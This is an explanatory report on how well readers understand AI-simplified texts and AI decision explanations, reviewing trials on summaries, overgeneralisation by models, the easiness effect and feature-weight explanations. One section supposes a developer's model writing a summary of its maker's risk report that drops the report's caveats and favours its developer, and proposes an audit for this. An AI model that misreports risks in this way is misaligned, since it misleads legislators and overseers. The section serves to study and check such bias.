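A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite the vendor's sixty pages in minutes for almost nothing. Three trials tested how well readers understood what such programs wrote, and the results seem to conflict. Guidroz and colleagues found that people understood a model's version better than the original text. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that people understood a model's summaries less well than summaries by human writers. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when readers questioned a chatbot and then received a summary tailored to them.

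| Trial | Model that wrote the text | Compared with | Readers | Right answers with the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidroz and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | The specialists' own text | 4,563 | 48.2%, against 44.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4 | A human plain language summary | 150 | Significantly fewer |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, after a chat | A human plain language summary | 50 | 9.83 out of 12, against 9.03 |

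The first two results are compatible, because a model's version can be easier than a research paper and still harder than a good human-written summary. The benefits officer has only the vendor's document, so the first trial is the better guide to what she would gain. A medical journal that already publishes summaries written by people should pay more attention to the second trial.

### Simplifying without losing anything

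Google's system is meant to make a text easier to read while keeping every fact. Ardila and Kakarmath (2025), in *Making complex text understandable*, distinguish this from summarising, which may drop information, and from explaining, which often adds some. Google released the system as a feature called Simplify in its iPhone app on the day it announced the trial.

Right answers rose by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. A vendor's document probably has more in common with texts on computing and law than with a paper on lung disease. But simplification tended to help most on questions that few readers of the original could answer, so it might help more with a very difficult document than these averages suggest.

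The overall gain of 3.9 points implies that in the other two subjects, biology and literature, readers of the simplified texts scored about two points lower. Chance could explain a difference that small, but those readers were still more confident in their answers than readers of the originals.

To develop the system, the researchers had one Gemini model rewrite short texts and another check the rewrites for fidelity. The checker split each original into claims and looked for each one in the rewrite. It also listed anything in the rewrite that matched none of them. It gave 4 penalty points for a falsehood, 3 for a serious distortion, 2 for a missing claim or a lost nuance, and 1 for smaller faults.

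For example, the vendor's sentence about irregular income contains three claims: the system is less accurate for these claimants, it learned mainly from people in permanent jobs, and the second fact explains the first. The plain rewrite given earlier keeps the first two but drops the "because", so it would lose 2 points.

A third Gemini model rated the readability of each rewrite from 1 to 10. The researchers subtracted a tenth of the penalty points from this rating and used the resulting score to choose better instructions for the writer over 824 rounds. An outright falsehood lowered the score by only 0.4 of a point, so a rewrite rated one point more readable than an accurate one could contain two falsehoods and still score higher.

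The trial's most successful rewrite contained errors of this kind. It was about a lung condition, and the share of readers who could say what the condition does to the lungs rose by 38 points. But the rewrite changed "increasingly recognized" to "becoming more common", when doctors may just be better at spotting the condition. It also changed a lack of specific treatments to "limited treatment options". The reported gain didn't reflect either error, because the question didn't cover those points.

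Some questions went worse after simplification. Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether chance or distorted wording was to blame.

### Competing with human writers

Guo and colleagues took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human summaries and asked GPT-4 for six more summaries of each. Four sets of instructions stressed simplicity, completeness, coherence and accuracy respectively, a fifth combined all four, and a sixth left the goal open. Each reader rated the summaries and answered three multiple-choice questions about each one, covering why the researchers did the study, how they did it and what they found.

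All six kinds of AI summary were easier to read than the human-written ones according to readability scores, and readers rated the two about the same. But readers answered more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. When they instead wrote down what they remembered, the difference was not significant. The summaries GPT-4 wrote when told to keep them simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

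One possible reason is that GPT-4 saw only the abstract, while a human writer could draw on the whole paper for background. People who thought a summary gave them the background they needed also tended to answer more questions correctly, which fits the Wisconsin study of a cardiologist's notes.

The trial has weaknesses that could have affected the result. A different language model, Llama 3, drafted the questions, and people reviewed them. Guo and colleagues do not specify which text the model worked from, and questions based on the human summaries would have favoured those summaries. Some of the paid volunteers also seem to have been careless. About half of the responses from self-described experts on a topic had no right answers, which is worse than guessing among four options would produce.

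Guo and colleagues tested whether ten automated measures could predict how well readers understand a summary. Many of these measures compare the words of a summary with those of a reference text. Only one, QAEval, significantly predicted comprehension. It generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a program can find the answers in the summary. This is close to testing a reader, and it could help a vendor discard bad drafts before recruiting any officers.

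### Letting readers ask first

Participants in Chan and colleagues' study read three expert summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it used the conversation to write each of them a personal summary. Of the 50 people, 27 scored higher with the chatbot and 13 scored lower. The average gain was 0.8 points out of 12, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 1.4.

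Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice with the questions may have helped them later. Scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study and jumped when the chatbot was introduced, which makes practice a less likely explanation, but the researchers could not rule it out. Many people also dropped out of the study. Of those who took part, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the last. The researchers compared each person only with themselves, so the dropouts could not have left one group with better readers. But the people who left may have been those who would have disliked the chatbot or learned little from it.

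It is also unclear which part of the treatment worked. The personal summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398, and readers had already discussed the topic. The discussion may matter more to the officer than the rewriting, because she could ask directly what share of flagged claims are faulty, if she knew to ask.

The researchers read the conversations of the five people who did worse by more than one point. One person asked about a programme to improve children's diet and exercise in nurseries. The chatbot described what such programmes usually involve, and the participant then gave answers that contradicted the review, which had found little or no effect. Another asked only for definitions and got several questions about the results wrong. In a third conversation, about a cough medicine, the chatbot stressed that doctors recommend it for children over two, and the participant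 didn't realise that the safety concern was about younger children. Little of what the chatbot said in these conversations was plainly false, so a fact-checker might have passed most of it.

Chan and colleagues also ran a separate test without human readers, having five models write summaries with and without a profile of the intended reader. Giving GPT-5.2 the profile reduced how well medical literature supported its extra explanations, from a score of 0.64 to 0.51. The check searched only five passages for each claim, so an unsupported explanation could still be correct.

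Some personal summaries also introduced or strengthened a prejudiced view of a group such as an ethnic minority. Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, did this most often, in 6.5 per cent of its summaries when the profile was written as a life story. The researchers found no cases with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. These figures are shaky because GPT-5.2 judged the summaries, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of human reviewers on only 60 per cent of the summaries they checked for bias.

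### Trials that only asked for opinions

The largest recent trials after Google's did not test comprehension. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of texts about *digital therapeutics*, which are programs that treat a medical condition. One trial covered insomnia and the other nicotine dependence, each with 500 South Korean adults. In each trial, half the participants read the manufacturer's explanation and half read GPT-4o's simplified version.

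Readers of the simplified insomnia text rated their understanding at 1.29 before reading and 1.61 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 4, so they still placed themselves below the midpoint. Readers of the original went from 1.34 to 1.38. The results for nicotine were similar. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test readers with factual questions. The simplified version also had clearer paragraphs and emphasis, while the original appeared as plain text.

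In Chan and colleagues' study, readers' ratings of a summary barely correlated with how much of it they understood. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* found that participants who did not know AI was involved rated a simplified scan report higher for trust than the conventional version. The researchers warn that these ratings may partly reflect fluent wording and do not show that the simplified report was more reliable.

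### What a simpler version can lose

A careful technical sentence often contains a hedge, a condition or a limit on who the finding applies to. These make the sentence longer and harder to read, so a program trying to simplify it may well cut them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, if it used the present tense for a result, or if it recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries had one, first after a simple request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

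| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. The Claude models were the exception, and across all the abstracts their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those written by specialists who summarise research for doctors.

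Some of these changes are harmless. Changing "coffee did not result in" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not" cause them counts as broadening, but Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements can be justified. Other changes could hurt somebody. One abstract reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the doses and the time limit and adding a claim about safety.

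The closest evidence on AI documents comes from Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*. They gave scientists from other fields summaries of computing papers, along with versions simplified by GPT-4o-mini. The scientists found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. But one original summary described a program that used an "arbitrary threshold" to sort translations into good and bad, and the model changed that phrase to "a chosen limit". If the city's vendor admitted that its cut-off for flagging claims was arbitrary, the same edit would hide the admission from the officer.

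Models may also be worse at conveying uncertainty when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models describe risk, cites research in which they were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. The sources that models summarise may also express less uncertainty than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23 per cent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, though other changes in the field could have contributed.

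Good instructions can prevent some of these losses. *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a blinded comparison. Assessors judged that ChatGPT had described the limits of the evidence adequately in 64 per cent of assessments, against 36 per cent for human writers. The researchers had given ChatGPT a long prompt based on the publisher's guidance, after earlier prompts produced summaries that omitted information, changed the meaning or contained fabrications. Two of the researchers did the judging, and the study did not test readers' comprehension, but it does show that human summaries are an imperfect standard too.

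All the models in these studies are older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may well do better. GPT-5.2 was the most faithful to its sources of the five models Chan and colleagues tested. But several of the newer models in the table broadened conclusions more often than the older ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4o-mini at answering questions about medical reviews but remained weak where the right answer was that there was no evidence. "We found no evidence of harm" is easy to confuse with "nobody has looked for harm", and a summary of an AI system's risks has to distinguish them.

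### A developer's model and its maker's risks

Suppose a developer's risk report contains this sentence:

> In two weeks of testing in English, with the safeguards switched on, our testers did not obtain usable instructions for attacking a power grid.

The developer asks its own model for a plain summary, which includes:

> The chatbot does not give instructions for attacking power grids.

The second sentence is much easier to read. A legislator who saw only that sentence would miss several limits on the finding.

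| Words left out | What the legislator might wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| "In two weeks of testing" | A patient attacker would fail too |
| "in English" | The result holds in every language |
| "with the safeguards switched on" | The model would be safe without them |
| "our testers did not obtain" | Nobody could obtain them |

A model could make this mistake when summarizing any company's report, but omitting the limits of a reassuring finding helps the developer, which then has little reason to correct the summary. The developer also writes the instructions, and can generate several summaries and publish the one it likes best. Training might also have biased the model toward its developer, though none of these trials tested for that.

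An auditor could test whether a model favours its own developer by taking the developer's report and replacing the names of the developer and its products with a rival's. The model would summarise each version twenty times, and the auditor would count how many of the stated risks and limits appeared in the summaries. If more appeared under the rival's name, the model would be favouring its developer. The test could miss this bias if the model recognised the report from other details, so a model from another company should summarise the report too.

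Even an unbiased summary needs checking against the report. Before anyone generates the summary, a specialist who does not work for the developer should list the claims that matter to a legislator, along with each claim's conditions and strength of evidence. The specialist should then check that the summary preserves each claim and adds nothing unsupported by the report. Google's scoring method is a useful start, but a false statement about a serious risk should block publication no matter how readable the summary is.

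Another model can do a first check, but it can't replace the specialist. It should preferably come from a different company, since models from the same family may miss the same errors. In Chan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91 per cent of the 77 medical claims. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about 18 claims in a report with 200.

The developer should publish the model's name and version and the prompt with the summary, so that others can repeat the exercise. It should also use the model's least random setting where it can. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at that setting than at a more typical one.

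After that, the summary still needs to be tested on readers, with questions based on the original report. If the questions are based on the summary, and the summary wrongly says that the chatbot never gives instructions for attacking power grids, a legislator who believes this will be marked correct.

Seo and colleagues had three psychiatrists compare each simplified text with the original, which is practical for a short document. The benefits office can manage with two reviewers, someone from the city's data team and an experienced officer. They could check a two-page notice in an afternoon, paying particular attention to every "may", "only" and "if" that the model removed.

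## Does easy reading make people overconfident?

Even if the two-page notice is accurate and plainly written, the benefits officer may understand every sentence and feel ready to judge the scoring system when she has learned only what the notice covers. Psychologists call a similar reaction to science texts the *easiness effect*. After reading a simplified text, lay people agree more with its claims, trust their own judgement of those claims more and feel less need to ask an expert.

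In two experiments, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012, *The seduction of easiness*) found that readers were more persuaded by easy scientific arguments than by difficult ones. After reading the easy arguments, they were also more confident in their own verdict and less inclined to turn to an expert. The researchers had invented the scientific claims, so no reader could already know whether they were true.

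The effect also appeared with real journalism. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which 73 German adults helped an imaginary friend decide whether health claims were true, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read two articles from publications for medical experts and two from the popular press, including the tabloid Bild. They found both kinds credible, but they agreed more with the popular articles and were less likely to want an expert's opinion afterwards. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, the researchers suspect that simplified accounts give readers "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". Tabloids probably also make bolder claims than publications for experts, so easy wording may not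 explain the whole difference.

A later experiment by the same group controlled the wording more tightly. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) reports on 43 students in Germany who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four short texts, two attributing climate change to human activity and two to the sun or the Earth's orbit. In each pair, one text used everyday words and the other used technical terms. The table shows their average ratings afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

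| | Easy texts | Difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Trust in their own judgement | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

The easy wording made a clear difference only when the text agreed with what the students already believed. The published averages imply that agreement rose by about 0.3 of a point after an easy text and fell by about 0.2 after a difficult one, so difficult wording also explains part of the gap. When students explained their verdicts on the difficult texts, about a third mentioned that the texts were hard to understand. Few mentioned how clear the easy texts were, so readers may not notice that easy wording has influenced them.

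Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) extended the research to video in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*. They showed 179 university students four animations of psychology studies, each about two minutes long, in which the narrator read either the plain language summary or the scientific abstract. Students rated the plain versions as more credible (5.2 against 4.6 out of 7) and felt better able to judge whether the study was right (3.5 against 3.1). They were not significantly more willing to decide without further information, and they were just as interested in reading the full paper. Even with the plain version, the average student's confidence was below the middle of the scale, so the videos do not seem to have made students feel like experts.

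### Why might easy text raise confidence?

One explanation is that sentences that take little effort to read feel familiar, and readers may take that feeling as a sign that the sentences are true or that they have mastered the subject. They may also assume that a simple text describes a simple subject.

*Gaining insight through explaining* (2021) cites an experiment that supports this explanation. Students watched either a fluent or a less fluent video lecture on the same material. Both groups learned the same amount, but those who saw the fluent lecture thought they had learned more.

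Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) argue that ease is generally a valid basis for judgement and that people can correct for it when it misleads them. This is plausible in everyday life, where subjects we know well do feel easier. But an editor can make a vendor's claim easier to read without making it truer, which makes ease a less reliable basis for judging the claim.

A second explanation is the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People believe they understand how something works until somebody asks them to explain it. In Rozenblit and Keil's original 2002 experiments, people became less confident that they understood mechanical objects and natural phenomena after trying to explain them in detail. The officer may have the same experience with the three reasons on her screen. "A recent change of address" seems to explain a score of 81 until a claimant asks why moving house should make an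 error more likely.

### Is the extra confidence deserved?

People who understand more have good reason to be more confident. The easiness experiments mostly compared ratings, without checking whether readers' confidence rose more than their knowledge. To show that readers are overconfident, researchers need to measure calibration, or how closely confidence matches knowledge.

Suppose 100 officers read a notice stating what share of flagged claims are faulty. With the old notice, 50 know the share, and 20 of the other 50 are sure of a wrong answer. With a plainer notice, 60 know the share, but 28 of the other 40 are sure of a wrong answer. Ten more officers now know the fact, and eight more are confidently wrong. The average score would reflect only the first change.

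Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, compared the lay summaries that scientists wrote for their papers in the science journal *PNAS* with simpler ones written by the language model GPT-4. In one experiment, readers of the simpler summaries thought the scientists more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent. In another, readers understood the science better from the simpler summaries. At least some of the confidence that such summaries produce may therefore be deserved.

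Most rewrites would probably affect credibility less than Markowitz found. Markowitz chose the five pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words, and told participants to base their judgements on how each summary was written. An officer reading a vendor's notice can also consider other evidence, such as whether last month's flags were right.

In the largest of these experiments, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*) gave 1,467 lay readers four short summaries and separately varied how easy and how scientific the writing was. Easier wording had no effect on trust, but a more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Vendors could exploit this too, by adding a few references and some technical detail to a weak claim.

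Confidence and knowledge can also change independently, as they did in the British trials of contracts and privacy policies and in parts of Google's trial. Shen and colleagues' flow chart raised scores but seemed no easier than a table. Plain wording does not always make readers overconfident, but a city can rule out overconfidence only by asking officers how sure they are of each answer.

### Readers who already know the subject

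Experienced officers may react differently from newcomers. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three online studies, each with about 200 people, using summaries of ten research papers. Each summary came in three versions, ranging from very plain to the researchers' own words, and had five sections that readers clicked to open. A science writer wrote the simpler versions for the first study, and language models wrote them for the other two.

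In the first study, people who had never heard of a topic rated the plainest version 1.5 points easier to read than the original, on a five-point scale, and felt 1.2 points more confident that they had understood it. People who knew the topic well rated all the versions about the same, but they skipped 0.7 more sections of the plainest version in the first study and 0.9 more in the second. Across all three studies, readers most often skipped the section on the research's limitations.

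Readers skipping the limitations could be a serious problem for a system card, but the evidence is thin. Limitations made up 25 per cent of the skipped sections, compared with the 20 per cent expected if people skipped at random. In the first study, only 26 of 597 responses came from people in the most familiar group. In the second, 54 of 573 responses came from people who said they had written research papers on the topic, compared with none in the first. Some of these people had probably just clicked through the survey.

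The plainest versions in the first two studies had also lost more than half of the original's information, so knowledgeable readers may have skipped sections because they expected to learn little. In the third study, August and colleagues told the model to explain details instead of removing them. The plainest version kept 98 per cent of the information but was twice as long as the original, and people who knew the topic no longer skipped significantly more of it. Newcomers asked for the full paper 11 percentage points more often after reading it. This contradicts the idea that easy text makes people stop looking for information, although one group in the first study had asked for the paper less often after the plainest version.

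An officer with ten years of experience might likewise decide that a very simple notice is for beginners and miss the paragraph on irregular income. Putting the main limitation in the first sentence is safer than putting it in its own section near the end.

### Remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to make readers of easy texts more cautious. The table includes results that Salzmann and colleagues summarise from earlier work.

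| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Say that the claim is disputed | Less agreement and less trust in one's own decision, but no change in credibility or the wish for an expert |
| Say that the topic is complex | A smaller easiness effect |
| Attribute the text to a source with low credibility | The easiness effect remained |
| Add a label saying that fact-checkers dispute the text | More doubt and a stronger wish for an expert, but easy texts still persuaded more |
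| Show a video about the easiness effect | No measurable change |
| Ask readers to explain the topic in writing | No drop in how much they thought they knew |

The first result comes from *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (Bromme, Britt and colleagues, 2013). A bibliography's summary of that paper is less encouraging. According to the summary, controversy did not weaken the effect of easy text on how much readers relied on themselves. In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler tested the fact-checking labels on 41 people who read invented health claims. The labels made readers more sceptical of both easy and difficult texts, which is useful when every text is false. Most statements in a system card are true, so a label that casts doubt on all of them would not help an overseer find the weak ones.

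Salzmann and colleagues showed students a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect, its causes and how to resist it. Students who had seen the video rated the animations' credibility only 0.15 points lower than those who had not, but the groups were small, so the true reduction could have been nearly half a point. Videos that have reduced other biases often lasted half an hour or more.

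In *Gaining insight through explaining*, 155 adults read a news article about an AI program that recognises comma-shaped clouds with 99 per cent accuracy but predicts severe weather with only 64 per cent. About half then explained the topic in writing for an acquaintance. The researchers expected this to reveal gaps in their knowledge, but the writers rated their knowledge about as highly as those who had only read the article. The writers were also slightly more inclined to rely on their own judgement, though this may be a chance result because the two groups did not differ significantly across all the attitudes measured.

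Most of the writers retold the article without explaining how the program worked. Of the 79 explanations, 62 gave a simple, conclusive account, and only eight mentioned scientific uncertainty or the fact that the writer had read just one source. Remembering a few facts may have made people feel better informed. The researchers also excluded anyone who wrote nothing or wrote nonsense, and these may have been the people who discovered they couldn't explain the topic.

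Teach-back may work better, because when a colleague asks the officer how many of ten flagged claimants have done nothing wrong, she finds out whether she knows.

None of these experiments tested adding a line about what the summary omits, such as "This notice does not cover how the system performs for people with disabilities." Such a line would be easy to test. It may reduce readers' trust, because *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* reports that lay readers who recognised findings as tentative also doubted the text more. Some loss of trust may be appropriate for an overseer.

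### When the reader's job is to doubt

A patient who trusts an accurate leaflet will probably take the right dose. A doctor has chosen the drug and a regulator has approved the leaflet, so the patient's extra confidence does little harm and may even help. But the officer has to catch the system's errors, and in the earlier example about seven in ten flagged claims are sound. She is less likely to catch those errors if an easy notice makes her feel she understands the system and need not ask anyone about it. A legislator who feels well informed after a two-page summary may likewise see no reason to call an independent expert.

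The climate experiment suggests that plain wording may make reassuring texts more convincing than it makes warnings. An officer who already believes that computers are accurate could find "the system is very reliable" more convincing in simple words, while simple wording might add nothing to "the system is often wrong". An experiment with 43 students is weak evidence for this, but a city could test both sentences on its own staff.

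Making overseers feel ignorant is also only a partial answer. *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes five studies in which people who felt ignorant gave more weight to experts. This deference helps if the officer calls the city's data team, but she may instead regard the vendor, or the system itself, as the expert and stop overriding scores. She needs to know which questions she can answer from the file, such as whether a letter explains a gap in the records, and which she should pass to someone else.

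A reader test can check for overconfidence by including a few questions that cannot be answered from the notice, each with "not stated in the notice" as an option. If officers who read the plain version score higher on the other questions but choose that option less often on these, they have learned more about the system but are worse at recognising what they have not learned.

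## Do lay people understand explanations of an AI system's decisions?

Lay people can usually understand the information in an explanation of a model's decision, but they have much more trouble noticing what is missing. They often fill the gap with a guess and treat it as part of the explanation. A hypothetical loan application shows how easily this happens and what harm it can do.

### One refusal explained four ways

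A woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank's system scores each application from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. The woman scores 47, while the average applicant scores 58. For simplicity, suppose that the system adds up points for each *feature*, or piece of information it uses.

The bank could send her a list of *feature weights* (also called feature importance), which show how far each feature moved her score from the average.

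| Feature | Her value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Last late payment | 8 months ago | −9 |
| Yearly income | €27,000 | −4 |
| Credit cards | 6 | −3 |
| Time in current job | 5 years | +5 |

The weights account for the whole score, since 58 − 9 − 4 − 3 + 5 = 47. SHAP, a common method of calculating them, starts from the average score, reveals her features one at a time and records how much the score changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. In a system that only adds points, the order makes no difference, and a weight is the points for her value minus the average applicant's points. Each €1,000 of income adds 1 point and the average income is €31,000, so the weight of her €27,000 income is 27 − 31, or −4.

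She can conclude that the late payment hurt her most, but the weights don't show whether to increase or decrease anything. Suppose the system favours people with three cards and deducts 3 points for having either one or six. An applicant with one card would see the same −3 as she does with six, but would need more cards rather than fewer.

The bank can answer that question with a *single-input chart*, technically called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. To draw one, the bank reruns the system with different values of one feature and keeps the rest of her application fixed. Her chart for credit cards would show a score of 47 with one card, 51 with three and 47 with six.

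These charts don't show how much each feature affected her score, though. The late payment lowered it by more than twice as much as her income did, because her income is close to the average and her payment record is not. Yet income would look far more important on the charts. Her income chart would climb by 50 points, from 30 at €10,000 to 80 at €60,000, while her chart for late payments might rise by only 15. Her charts also may not apply to her neighbour. In many real systems, one feature changes the effect of another, so extra income might count for less for someone with a permanent job.

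A *counterfactual* describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "With €3,000 more in income, you would have got the loan." The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested this kind of information in its ruling on credit scores. The example gives the applicant a target, and it is correct, since the extra income would add three points and bring her score to the 50 she needs. But it doesn't mean that her income was the main reason for the refusal, or that she has no other option, since closing three credit cards would have brought her score to 51.

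Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and which change counts as smallest depends on how the programmer compares €3,000 with three cards. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues studied 41 people in realistic credit scenarios and point out that applicants may disagree with designers about how much effort a change takes (*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, 2025). A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval, because the bank may replace the system before the applicant applies again.

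Finally, the bank could give the list of weights to a language model and ask for a paragraph:

> We declined your application mainly because of a recent late payment, which suggests difficulty managing money. Your income was also slightly below our minimum. Earning more and holding fewer credit cards would improve your chances.

This version is the easiest to read, but she can't tell which parts of it came from the numbers. The late payment did matter most, but the system only deducts points for it and doesn't consider why she paid late. The bank also has no required level of income. The advice about cards happens to be right, but the model couldn't have derived it from the weights, which don't show the direction of an effect. She can rely only on the parts of the paragraph that somebody has checked against the system.

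### What readers wrongly conclude

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested whether lay people notice such limits in *Explanation Navigator*. They trained a small neural network on real credit records and presented its output as a score out of 100 for people who wanted a higher credit card limit. Applicants needed 50 points, and the system used six features, including the share of payments made on time and the number of past loans.

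The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, for more than an hour each. They showed the participants feature weights, single-input charts and a counterfactual for an applicant with a score of 31. For each explanation, they asked which three features had mattered most, whether a certain feature had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what would bring the score to 50. No single explanation had enough information to answer all four questions, but the participants rarely said so.

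| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | A feature's weight shows what would happen if its value rose | 4 |
| Feature weights | The plus and minus signs show what to change | 3 |
| Single-input charts | The feature with the steepest or most striking curve mattered most | 9 |
| Single-input charts | The applicant's place on the curve shows whether the feature helped or hurt | 6 |
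| Single-input charts | Other applicants have the same curves | 9 |
| Counterfactual | The features to change are the ones that mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the present value helped or hurt | 4 |

One participant noted that three features had negative weights, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". This misreading of the weights implies that the woman with six credit cards should apply for another.

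Seeing all the explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to choose a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One person decided from a curve that the applicant's number of loans had helped, then took the fact that the counterfactual didn't mention loans as proof. The researchers also tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. People got the right information from it, but it didn't explain why the chart they had started with couldn't answer the question, and several kept their original reading.

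The researchers therefore built a chatbot that corrects the misreading before answering the question. If someone looking at a single-input chart asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains that the chart varies one feature at a time and so can't be used to rank them, then shows the feature weights.

Researchers tested a chatbot that explains the limits of AI explanations. The 316 participants were adults, most of whom reported limited knowledge of AI. Half saw explanations that used feature weights, and half saw single-input charts. Each half was split into three groups. The first had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. The second also had a chatbot that explained the limits, and the third had a full version of the chatbot that also showed a better explanation. Everyone practised on two applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions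 about each. The researchers then removed the chatbot and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The right answer to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | Explanation and note | Chatbot that explains limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights, answerable questions | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Feature weights, unanswerable questions | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
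| Single-input charts, unanswerable questions | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Random guessing would have got roughly a quarter of the unanswerable questions right. People who had only feature weights did about that well, and people who had only single-input charts did worse, so the charts seem to have led them towards wrong answers.

Users of the full chatbot also got more of the answerable questions right, so they hadn't simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything. The gain was 13.4 percentage points with single-input charts. But minutes after practising, they still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

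The trial probably overstates how much the chatbot helped. Before using it, people saw sample questions, such as whether the explanation described only this applicant or showed patterns across many applicants. These closely resembled the test questions, and the group without a chatbot never saw them. That group also spent about 10 minutes on the whole study, compared with 16 for users of the full chatbot.

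No group in the trial read the same corrections as ordinary text, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot would do better than a printed note. A bank could print "This list does not show whether a higher or lower figure would help you" under the weights at almost no cost. The chatbot also makes mistakes. It picked the right tool for 83 of the 100 user questions that Xuan and colleagues checked.

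### Other tests of understanding

An earlier experiment suggested that easily understood explanations make this kind of error more likely. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 adults four explanations of invented medical predictions. For each explanation, participants judged two statements, one that could be determined from the explanation and one that could not, with "cannot infer" as an option.

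| Explanation | Right about what it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Feature weights for the system as a whole | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The system's full structure | 50% |

On the statements that the explanations did not settle, people scored highest with counterfactuals, at 39 per cent. They did significantly worse with the map and the feature weights, although they understood these explanations best. With the feature weights and the full structure, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

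A stricter test is whether readers can predict what the system will do with a new case. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI system. Each group saw either no explanation, feature weights, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. For the loan applicant, a range might be "an income between €30,000 and €35,000".

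Only the group with ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than the group with no explanation. The researchers treat this as a sign of better understanding, but participants could see the AI's estimate, so they might have improved just by following it more closely. When participants later predicted the AI's estimates for new houses, no group did significantly better than any other. Ranges may therefore help people use an estimate without teaching them how the system works.

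Prose may help with comprehension more than charts do. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by David Martens and others in which a language model turned feature weights into short stories. On a test of how well they understood the system's reasoning, people who read the stories did much better than people who read the raw weights. But the stories did not change how often people agreed with the system. Other studies of such texts still rely on readers' opinions. For instance, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding and perceived trust.

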